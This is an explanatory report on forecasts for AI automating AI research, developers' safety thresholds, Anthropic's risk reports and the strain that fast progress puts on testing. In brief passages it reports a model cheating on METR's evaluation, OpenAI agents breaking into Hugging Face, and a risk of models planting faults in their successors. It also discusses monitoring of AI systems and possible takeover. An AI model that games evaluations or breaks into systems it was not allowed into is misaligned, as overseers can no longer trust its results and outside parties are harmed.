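A self-sustaining loop could also stay limited to a narrow set of abilities. It requires AI to keep getting better at improving AI software, but not necessarily at running a business or treating patients. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. Mathematics and programming could advance rapidly while progress stayed slow in work whose results take months to judge. The acceleration could also spread more broadly. For example, an AI system that only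 pursues better benchmark scores might discover how to build models that keep learning from a few examples while in use, which would help in almost every kind of work.

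## When do forecasters expect AI to do AI research on its own?

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, concluded that an AI system able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Three months earlier, the member with the shortest timelines had given even odds of that happening before 2029. Other forecasts for automated AI research range from 2028 to the early 2030s. Forecasters disagree about the speed of progress, and many are also forecasting different events. The main evidence for 2027 is METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled. That makes 2027 a serious possibility, but the evidence that it is the most likely year is weak.

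### What each forecast is about

The least demanding milestone is an automated coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define this as an AI system so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The engineers might still be useful at that point, but losing them would hurt the company less than losing the AI.

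A superhuman AI researcher is a bigger step. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The company could then build the AI's successor without people, though it might still have staff set the goals and check the results. The update's third milestone, top-expert-dominating AI, matches or beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, including those unrelated to AI research.

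A forecaster can expect these milestones to arrive at different times. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the group, expected an automated coder by November 2027 but gave only a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

OpenAI's date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher is a target, not a forecast. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it an internal goal that the company might "totally fail" to reach, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, which relays an article in The Guardian.

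After METR's report, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project worried that humanity might lose control of its future within three to 12 months. thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a potential AI takeover within six to 12 months. Both statements are about control, and neither gives a date by which AI will do all AI research.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development. If companies or governments did slow it, the dates could be wrong even if the group had judged the technology correctly.

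### From a time horizon to a date

In the group's model, an AI system's ability depends on effective compute, which combines training compute with the efficiency of the methods. The forecaster decides what time horizon an automated coder would need, and the model converts that into the effective compute required. It then simulates how fast effective compute will grow, given more chips, more staff and help from AI.

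A simpler calculation leaves out effective compute and extends the horizon directly:

months to wait = *T* × log<sub>2</sub>(*H*<sub>required</sub> / *H*<sub>now</sub>)

The group uses the 80 percent horizon, which Naam puts at about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If an automated coder needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow 500-fold. That is about nine doublings, which would take three years if the horizon doubles every four months.

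The table shows how the date changes under other assumptions. In the last column, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, which is a simple way to account for feedback.

| Required 80% horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months | 4 months at first, then 10% shorter each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | March 2028 | September 2027 | June 2027 |
| 1 working year | May 2030 | April 2029 | April 2028 |
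| 3 working years | February 2031 | October 2029 | July 2028 |

Tripling the required horizon delays the date by about six months if the doubling time stays at four months, but by less than three months if each doubling takes less time than the last. In the last column, AI would reach a horizon of any length within 40 months of the start.

The group's full model includes two kinds of feedback. Effective compute can grow faster as AI helps with research, and the horizon can rise faster than exponentially as effective compute grows. Current data provide little evidence about the second effect. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the model, arguing that changing this one setting can move the group's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

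Forecasts can also easily count AI's help with research twice. Earlier versions of AI Futures Project's model assumed that AI had not yet sped up research, so they included any speed-up already in the recent horizon trend in the normal pace of progress, then added AI's help on top. The group corrected this in August because the assumption had begun to make its forecasts too early.

Nobody knows the required horizon either, and the group concedes that no finite horizon may be enough. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, Cotra gives a reason to consider short horizons. A project that takes months usually consists of many shorter pieces, unlike debugging a single fault, which is hard to divide among several people. If all long projects could be divided this way, agents that reliably did 80-hour tasks could complete projects of any size, with some agents acting as managers. Cotra thinks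 this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. But she expects it to work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, and the first row of the table shows how much earlier the date would be in that case.

### How the forecasts moved before November

*AI 2027*, published by AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes agents that automate coding and then AI research in 2027, setting off an intelligence explosion. By the end of 2025, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. METR later reported a large speed-up of this kind, which contradicted the group's more cautious assumption.

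The medians for an automated coder then moved earlier again:

| Forecaster | January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | 80% range in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
| Brendan Halstead | – | – | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |

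*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives two main reasons for the April revision. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four because METR's new suite and newly tested models showed faster growth. He also cut the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The first change extends a measured trend, while the second is a judgment about how good an agent has to be. In the table above, without any feedback, the faster doubling accounts for 13 or 14 months of the resulting change and the lower requirement for about nine. Kokotajlo's median moved by about a year and a half, less than the two combined, as one would expect if his model makes later doublings shorter.

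By August the group preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the method assumes that the amount above 1 doubles at regular intervals:

months to wait = *T* × log<sub>2</sub>( (*u*<sub>required</sub> − 1) / (*u*<sub>now</sub> − 1) )

Kokotajlo's median values were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months and gives May 2028. A required uplift of 32, the full model's value, would delay the date by only three or four months. The group therefore finds uplift more useful than time horizons, for which plausible requirements differ enormously.

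Uplift is much harder to measure. Kokotajlo took 1.04, the figure from METR's trial with programmers, as roughly a lower bound on current uplift. Starting from that figure would move the date to spring 2030. Evidence for the doubling time comes largely from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The two surveys used different samples, the first made up of 30 especially heavy users of Claude Code, and different averages, a median in one and a geometric mean in the other.

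A third method uses a company's revenue. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index, so a forecaster can guess how much revenue a company with an automated coder would have, convert that to a score on the index, and estimate when the company's models will reach it. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weak evidence for those dates, because the forecasters chose the inputs themselves. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views, and Lifland had looked at results from the simple uplift model before choosing his values.

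### The November update

METR's report on Anthropic changed the forecasts far more than any of the new methods had. Lifland and his co-authors inferred from METR's estimates that AI alone had made the company's progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 percent.

Lifland and his coauthors all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, though Lifland's median was previously around 2030. Their estimates of the chance that AI will outperform top experts before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent.

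Lifland and colleagues give dates from several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's ratings of how much research is automated | late 2027 |
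| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right conclusions from them. In a typical run of the filtered model, AI had already matched a median human researcher's taste by September 2026. That is plausible for problems with a clear score, where Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.5 outperformed the best expert. It is not yet plausible for open questions like those Kirgis and colleagues set.

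Most of these methods don't model how further automation would speed up research, so their dates could be too late. Other weaknesses could make the dates too early. Nearly all the methods draw on Anthropic's scores, surveys or ratings, so their evidence overlaps. Extending the automation ratings also assumes that a task "led" by Claude under supervision is almost fully automated. In Todd's version of that extrapolation, quoted by thezvi, Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, and near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

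Another problem with the earliest date is that it relies on keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate. This treats the estimate as correct, although METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3 from all causes. Suppose a speed-up of 1.7 initially had a 4 percent chance, and METR was six times as likely to report what it did if the speed-up was really that large. The chance would then rise to 20 percent, not to certainty. The sixfold figure is invented, and the 4 percent comes from a model that the group now thinks was wrong, so the right answer could be much higher. But an unreliable measurement shouldn't completely override the earlier forecast. Also requiring the runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 moved the dates later.

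### Reasons to expect a later date

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes how much AI speeds up AI research. He argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers seven times faster, the company should prefer losing 98 percent of them, or 91 percent of its computing power for experiments, to giving up its AI models. He doubts that the researchers would agree. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that a team would give up 30 percent of its computing power or 40 percent of its people to keep the latest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2.

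Greenblatt's rule, which gives computing power an exponent of 0.45, turns these answers into an estimate of uplift. With 30 percent less computing power, progress falls to 0.7<sup>0.45</sup>, or 85 percent, of its old rate. To make up the difference, labour must become about 1.3 times as productive. Tadepalli calculates that this would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12 percent, though he expects the true uplift to be somewhat higher.

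The comparison with GPT-5.2 excludes everything AI had contributed by December 2025, but METR's reference period ended only two months earlier, so the two results cover similar progress. The results come from different companies, and a hypothetical question about giving up colleagues is hard to answer, so the survey can't refute METR's estimate. But it shows that researchers can give a much lower figure when asked to consider what they would give up.

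Tadepalli also points out that Google DeepMind's new Gemini models had largely closed the gap with OpenAI and Anthropic in publicly released models. If access to the best internal models now determined who leads, he argues, a company with weaker ones should have fallen further behind. He accepts that OpenAI and Anthropic may still have better internal models. DeepMind's progress is stronger evidence against a self-reinforcing lead for one company than against a general acceleration, because all three companies can use AI to speed up their research.

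He has a stronger objection to the last step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that outdoes experts in every field. METR studied research at one AI company, and its evidence doesn't show how quickly AI will master work for which data are scarce or results are hard to judge. The report gives people who already expected that step to be slow no reason to change their minds.

Members of the AI Futures Project had raised other possible delays in August. Lifland thought the model might understate shortages of training data, particularly where synthetic data can't fully replace real examples. Halstead suggested that an AI system's honesty and judgment could become the bottleneck. If those improve more slowly than technical skill, people will have to keep checking the work, and growth in uplift will slow.

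Doublings would also take longer if computing power grew more slowly, or once reinforcement learning could no longer take a growing share of training budgets. The forecast date would be later if it were based on the horizon from OpenAI's real work instead of METR's benchmark. Naam puts that horizon at about 16 minutes in October 2026, at 80 percent success. Reaching a working year would take nearly 13 more doublings, which at four months each would last until early 2031. That may be too pessimistic, because the working-year requirement was chosen for benchmark tasks and doesn't carry over to real work.

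The main forecasts differ in both event and date:

| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated coder | median November 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 |
| thezvi, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | target of March 2028 |
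| METR, February 2026 | 99% automation of AI research and development | about 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

METR made its 2032 forecast half a year before its work at Anthropic, so it wasn't responding to the November forecasts. The model behind the forecast has the advantage of simplicity, but it treats programming and research taste as a single skill. If research taste lags behind programming, 2032 could be too early, even though newer evidence suggests faster progress.

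### How earlier forecasts have fared

On 14 January 2026, when the longest 50 percent horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She gave 15 hours as her 20th percentile and 40 as her 80th. Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours. On 5 March Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and raised her guess to over 100 hours.

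She clearly lost confidence in her January forecast, but it is less clear that the forecast was wrong. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would grow from 12 hours in February to nearly 100 by the end of December, close to her second guess. Todd's index-based estimate of 30 to 40 hours, however, lies within her original range.

Ryan Greenblatt was also too cautious about the trend. In August 2025, he thought AI was unlikely to do one-month tasks with 80 percent reliability by the start of 2028, and he thought fully automated AI research before then would mostly require a breakthrough that broke the trend. If the 80 percent horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from four hours in April 2026, it will reach a working month in November 2027, before the date he gave. However, Greenblatt also doubted that full automation would follow so soon after AI could do one-month tasks. For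 2026, he expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3, well below METR's central estimate.

Other forecasts were too early. The model published with *AI 2027* predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than an automated coder, in December 2028. Lifland didn't fully trust the model and kept his own median at 2030. In August 2026, he still thought 2030 looked more accurate. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI", its term for something close to general AI, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* called this unlikely, and as of August 2026 Anthropic didn't rate any of its research as fully automated.

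Kokotajlo's longer forecasting record is better than most. In 2021 he wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader could mistake it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. The blog's author helped write *AI 2027*, so this isn't a neutral review.

AI Futures Project also grades *AI 2027* against events. In April 2026 it estimated that the real pace was roughly 65 percent of the scenario's. In August it estimated 70 to 90 percent, depending on which measures it used and how it combined them. It calculated that at 75 percent, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. *AI 2027* did well on coding in early 2026 but wrongly predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by the middle of the year. The group's biggest numerical error was overestimating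 how much the public would care about AI.

In August, the group judged AI's effect on research to be far behind the scenario, partly because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. In November, it put the same effect five months ahead. Research can't have changed that much in three months unless progress was extraordinarily abrupt, so most of the reversal must come from new information about what was already happening at Anthropic. Another revision of METR's estimate could move the forecasts just as far.

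## When do developers' safety rules call for stronger protection, and has that point been reached?

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI that speeds up AI research. It based the decision on models it expected to build. In a document dated the day before, it had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Google DeepMind rates its Gemini 4 Argon model below its own thresholds, and OpenAI's highest threshold requires a much larger acceleration than Anthropic's. People still dispute whether Anthropic had already met its threshold in the summer, largely because the threshold is a pace of progress, which no test of a single model can measure.

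### Where three companies draw the line

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's safety policy calls for stronger protection. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon among the developers whose policies address AI that improves AI. The danger is less direct than with weapons. Someone who stole such a model would gain a research workforce, and a company that relied on it could overlook faults the model had built into its successor.

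OpenAI's definitions below come from its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, and Google DeepMind's come from its *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out Anthropic's current wording.

| Developer | Threshold | What counts as reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replacement | One model could stand in for all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost |
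| Anthropic | Doubled pace | Two years of progress in one, with AI plausibly behind a substantial part of the change |
| OpenAI | High | The model helps every researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI | Critical | A superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
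| Google DeepMind | Acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |
| Google DeepMind | Automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a fivefold speed-up in AI progress, while Anthropic's threshold requires a twofold one. METR would not have been surprised by a threefold speed-up at Anthropic, but even that would be well short of OpenAI's threshold. Two companies progressing equally fast could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether they need stronger protection.

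OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it plans no release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says OpenAI had not yet settled on those safeguards when it published the framework. A later critique, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that OpenAI never defined adequate mitigations and gives no criterion for a superhuman research scientist. It also notes that the GPT-5.5 system card names outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement. METR partly filled that gap when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but it couldn't establish a robust time horizon because the model cheated.

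OpenAI tightened its practice in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and early evidence suggested that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work on stronger monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. Axios reported that summer that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, but it isn't clear that a new self-improvement threshold has replaced the one from 2025. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but no separate tier for self-improvement.

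According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of its research thresholds as not reached. FutureSearch sees a roughly 30 percent chance that a crossing will be reported by late 2027. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Both statements can be true, since early signs can fall short of a substantial acceleration. But the framework doesn't specify how large an acceleration must be to count as substantial, so outsiders can't check the rating.

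### How Anthropic arrived at "two years in one"

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks, and the company has changed its thresholds for AI research capabilities several times. In March 2025 it set two. A model would cross the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic would then have to write a case identifying the most pressing risks from a model with harmful goals and explaining how it had reduced them. A model would cross the higher threshold if it dramatically accelerated the growth of AI capabilities.

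On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the lower line. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which removed the lower line and no longer relied on that judgment. In exchange, the company promised regular risk reports on all the models it had released.

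Version 3.0 set the line at compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. In April, version 3.1 specified the first meaning. In Cotra's model of research at Anthropic, doubling researchers' productivity makes overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Under the productivity reading, the fourfold gain that staff reported with Claude Mythos Preview would have crossed the line, if their reports were accurate.

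The current wording adds several conditions. Anthropic compares its pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. It must be plausible that automation, and not extra staff or computing power, explains a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. The threshold also applies if Anthropic expects a doubling that hasn't happened yet.

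### What Anthropic plans to do at that point

Anthropic has linked the threshold to security and internal monitoring. It wants to record all critical work on AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, including its own AI systems as well as its employees. It calls this goal "eyes on everything". Anthropic warns in its prospectus that without such records, parts of its work could become too hard for any group of people to understand and control.

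Anthropic also plans to do ambitious security research and to check its models' goals systematically with adversarial tests and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. It wants its own testers to find more ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programmes combined, a target that outsiders can at least measure.

These are plans, which Anthropic keeps separate from stricter recommendations for the whole industry that it says it cannot commit to alone. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company means to have the protections in place by the time it reaches the line. If it recognizes six months late that it has crossed the line, it could spend those months with models that need protection it hasn't finished building.

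### The February report

In its first risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it. Anthropic had relied on a weak staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating it fully. That omission was more serious than the miscount, because METR would describe this situation at Anthropic in November.

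METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It was persuaded by evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. Anthropic agreed to revise the report. In the updated version of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which anticipates these changes, METR still doesn't consider the conclusion adequately supported.

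The absence of reports from users was reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, which the public had used for three months. It can't be used to assess a model that only the developer's staff have used, as was the case for Anthropic's most capable models by the autumn.

### Saturated tests and a factor just under two

Anthropic published its second risk report, covering February to July, on 14 August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company again rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction, because models now passed its best tests of research tasks. However, METR's summary of the February report gives the earlier rating as "very low".

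Saturated tests make it hard to show that a model is below a threshold. A model's failures at tasks that an automated researcher would need to do are evidence that it can't replace people, but that evidence is gone once the model passes nearly all of those tasks. Passing them doesn't prove that the model has crossed the threshold either, since agents that do well on scored tasks have produced poor papers on open questions.

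Anthropic therefore relied more on estimates of its pace. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company believed AI was making its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast. Anthropic was fairly confident that the speed-up had begun in 2025 for reasons other than AI, and believed that AI had become a key factor in sustaining it. METR later reached much the same view of the causes.

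In its November review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed what it calls Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These judgments are consistent because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In the private version of the report, Anthropic had conceded that the acceleration might already have exceeded a factor of two.

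The word "plausible" was cautious. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July. They disagreed more about how Anthropic should describe a borderline case to the public than about the models.

### Anthropic changes its answer

Ajeya Cotra went further, writing after METR's report appeared that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold looked as if it had already been crossed (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). She was responding to METR's assessment of the situation in October, when Anthropic had newer models and METR's best estimate of the speed-up was about twofold, so her view doesn't contradict her colleagues' doubts about July.

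Anthropic first replied on 5 November, when Sam McCandlish promised an analysis of where the company stood against its policy. In the documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic had written on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it updated them to say that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

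In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic says it doesn't consider the model to have met the threshold, though it calls this assessment uncertain. It adds that the model doesn't seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers. This doesn't conflict with the filing, because the card covers a finished model and the filing is a forecast. The forecast is hard to assess because Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Anthropic said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied, and as of 12 November Zinner had found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page.

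Where the disclosure appeared may have affected its wording. A company lists risks in a prospectus partly to protect itself from investors who might later complain that they weren't warned, so it has a reason to admit early that a threshold has been crossed. In a safety report it may have the opposite incentive, because people will expect it to take costly action once it admits this.

At the end of November Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, and pausing general releases of new frontier models. Anthropic also barred any new model that advances the frontier from helping with research on later models for 14 days, except for safety work. More than 100 employees moved to security, compliance and safeguards, according to Dima (2026), in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală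 pentru inteligența artificială*. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had said in April that it remained free to take such measures even where its policy doesn't require them.

### What the doubling is measured against

The disagreement about July and October is partly about the baseline. On METR's estimates, Anthropic's pace has doubled, but without AI it would have risen only about 1.2-fold. The two comparisons in the policy therefore give different answers:

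pace now / pace in the reference period = 2

pace now / pace now without AI = 2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

On the historical comparison, Anthropic has just reached the line, and AI accounts for most of the change, which supports Cotra's reading. If "what Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions" means a present-day Anthropic whose staff have no AI, the company is still below the line, and would reach it only if AI were responsible for the entire doubling. METR's uncertainty about both numbers is much larger than the gap between 1.7 and 2, so better wording would remove only part of the disagreement.

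The result also depends on which years are used as the reference period. Epoch AI's index has risen nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before, and few people think AI was doing much AI research at the time. Compared with 2018 to 2024, the industry's pace had therefore nearly doubled before the events that the threshold is meant to detect. This is a good reason for the extra comparison with the fastest progress achieved without AI, but using the fastest period also makes the threshold harder to meet. If Anthropic had once managed 20 index points a year without AI, instead of the 15 that METR's figures imply for the reference period, it would now need 40 to meet the threshold, and its recent pace is 29.

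No one can observe how quickly Anthropic would work today without AI. Its staff can estimate how much slower they would be, but people have judged this badly before. Anthropic could give some teams weaker models for a few months and compare their progress with that of other teams, though this would obviously put those teams at a disadvantage. Even then, the teams with weaker models would benefit from code and ideas that others had produced with better ones.

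### A pace becomes visible late

If the pace of progress suddenly doubles from 15 to 30 index points a year, a company's best model will be less than four points above the old trend after three months. A cautious analyst would wait for more models before calling this an acceleration, but the company would already be using the faster process to build those models.

Anthropic warned in its prospectus in October that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. In early November it added that this had already happened. METR's assessment, the most thorough so far, appeared about a year after the speed-up it describes began.

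The words "or expect" are meant to solve this problem, and they did allow Anthropic to act before benchmark scores were conclusive. However, the decision then depends on a forecast instead of a measurement. METR could examine data on acceleration that had already occurred. It also saw Anthropic's forecasts for future models, but the company's redactions prevented it from describing them. The public therefore knows what Anthropic decided but can't tell whether a more cautious forecaster would have made the same decision months earlier.

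### Who holds the evidence

The developer produces the forecasts and most of the measurements, and it also decides how much a reviewer may see and publish. In November, METR could at least disclose whether its findings depended on material that Anthropic had redacted. The terms were less favourable in October, when *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

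Anthropic has given up a little of this control. Since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, can request outside reviews of risk reports and must approve the reviewers. The company has also disclosed unflattering facts, including an eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on the August report, thezvi, who was at first sceptical of such reports, credits Anthropic with revealing a great deal that it didn't have to. Candour about past mistakes is encouraging, but it doesn't let anyone recalculate whether the pace is 1.7 or 2.

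The critique of OpenAI's framework proposes that independent bodies decide when a company has crossed a threshold. This would remove the conflict of interest, but it wouldn't make the pace much easier to measure. Even METR, with far more data than the public has, could give only a wide range.

### Other ways to draw the line

A developer could act at a lower speed-up, such as 1.5. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported an acceleration of at least that much in September, two months before the company declared that it had met its threshold. But a single exceptional release could more easily cause a false alarm at a lower threshold. A sensible response would be to require less burdensome measures, such as fuller records and an outside review, at the lower threshold, and to delay training only at the higher one.

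Another option is to keep the same threshold but require developers to act unless they can show that a model is below it. In August, OpenAI responded to Astra when it concluded that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities, without waiting for proof that the model had them. By that standard, Anthropic would have had to act in August too, because it had written privately that it might plausibly have exceeded a factor of two. The disadvantage is that developers can rule out very little when tests are poor, so the rule could end up applying to every model without distinguishing between them.

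The share of work that is automated is a useful measure because it changes before the results of the research do. Anthropic's index rose steeply between February and August, and the company could see this without agreeing on a reference period. But the share is only loosely related to the speed of research. By Amdahl's law, even if the 26 percent of the work that Claude led took no time, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The share also leaves out AI's help with work that people lead, so a threshold set at AI leading half of all work would have missed the acceleration that METR found.

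A threshold that counted work in which people and AI collaborate would have the opposite problem, because nearly all of Anthropic's research had already reached that level by August. Claude also assigns the ratings, so on their own they are a poor basis for deciding how closely to watch Claude. Such shares are more useful as a trigger for investigation. A rise as steep as Anthropic's would justify an immediate outside check of the company's pace, even though that pace can't be measured from the rise itself.

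## How do shorter gaps between models change testing and monitoring?

Checking a company's models takes weeks or months, and the company keeps improving them in the meantime. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow 1.6-fold during an 11-week review like the one at Anthropic, and tenfold between yearly audits. Tests go out of date sooner, and new ones take longer to build, so developers depend more on monitoring models while they are in use, with tools that are newer and less proven than the tests.

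### How long a test result stays current

If horizons double every *T* months, they grow by a factor of 2<sup>*t*/*T*</sup> in *t* months. The table applies this to several kinds of oversight, at the recent pace and at the older pace of one doubling every seven months.

| Activity or interval | Length | Growth at 7 months per doubling | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One METR time-horizon evaluation | 2 weeks | 1.05 times | 1.1 times |
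| METR's review at Anthropic | 11 weeks | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| Release of Claude Opus 4.6 to METR's review of the risk report on it | 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| METR's January 2026 task suite to its successor | 9.7 months | 2.6 times | 6.5 times |
| Yearly audit | 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |

Suppose a safety assessment holds for models with horizons up to twice as long as the best model's when the work began. At the recent pace, new models pass that limit 3.6 months after the work begins. If the assessment takes 11 weeks, people can rely on it for only about five weeks once it is finished. At the older pace, they could have relied on it for four and a half months. Halving the doubling time cuts the assessment's useful life by about three-quarters because the work still takes 11 weeks.

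These figures describe benchmark tasks. Naam argues that agents' abilities in real research are growing far more slowly, and OpenAI's data support him when its agents' time horizon is measured at 80 percent success. At the rate that horizon grew from March to October, it would lengthen only about 1.4-fold in a year. Measured at 50 percent success, though, it would lengthen about fivefold, so a yearly audit would be badly out of date on that measure too.

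The first edition of the International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries back, came out in January 2025. By October, Bengio and colleagues had concluded that a single annual report couldn't keep up with AI progress, and they published the first of a series of shorter updates.

### Why longer tasks make tests slower to build

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger task suite on 29 January 2026. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the suite "nearly saturated". On 8 May, 99 days after the release, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

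The suite became outdated faster than the trend implied. The longest horizon in METR's January results was 5 hours 20 minutes, and at 3.6 months per doubling, horizons should have taken nearly six months to reach 16 hours. But Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours, came out a week after the suite. Test builders have to allow for jumps like this as well as the average pace.

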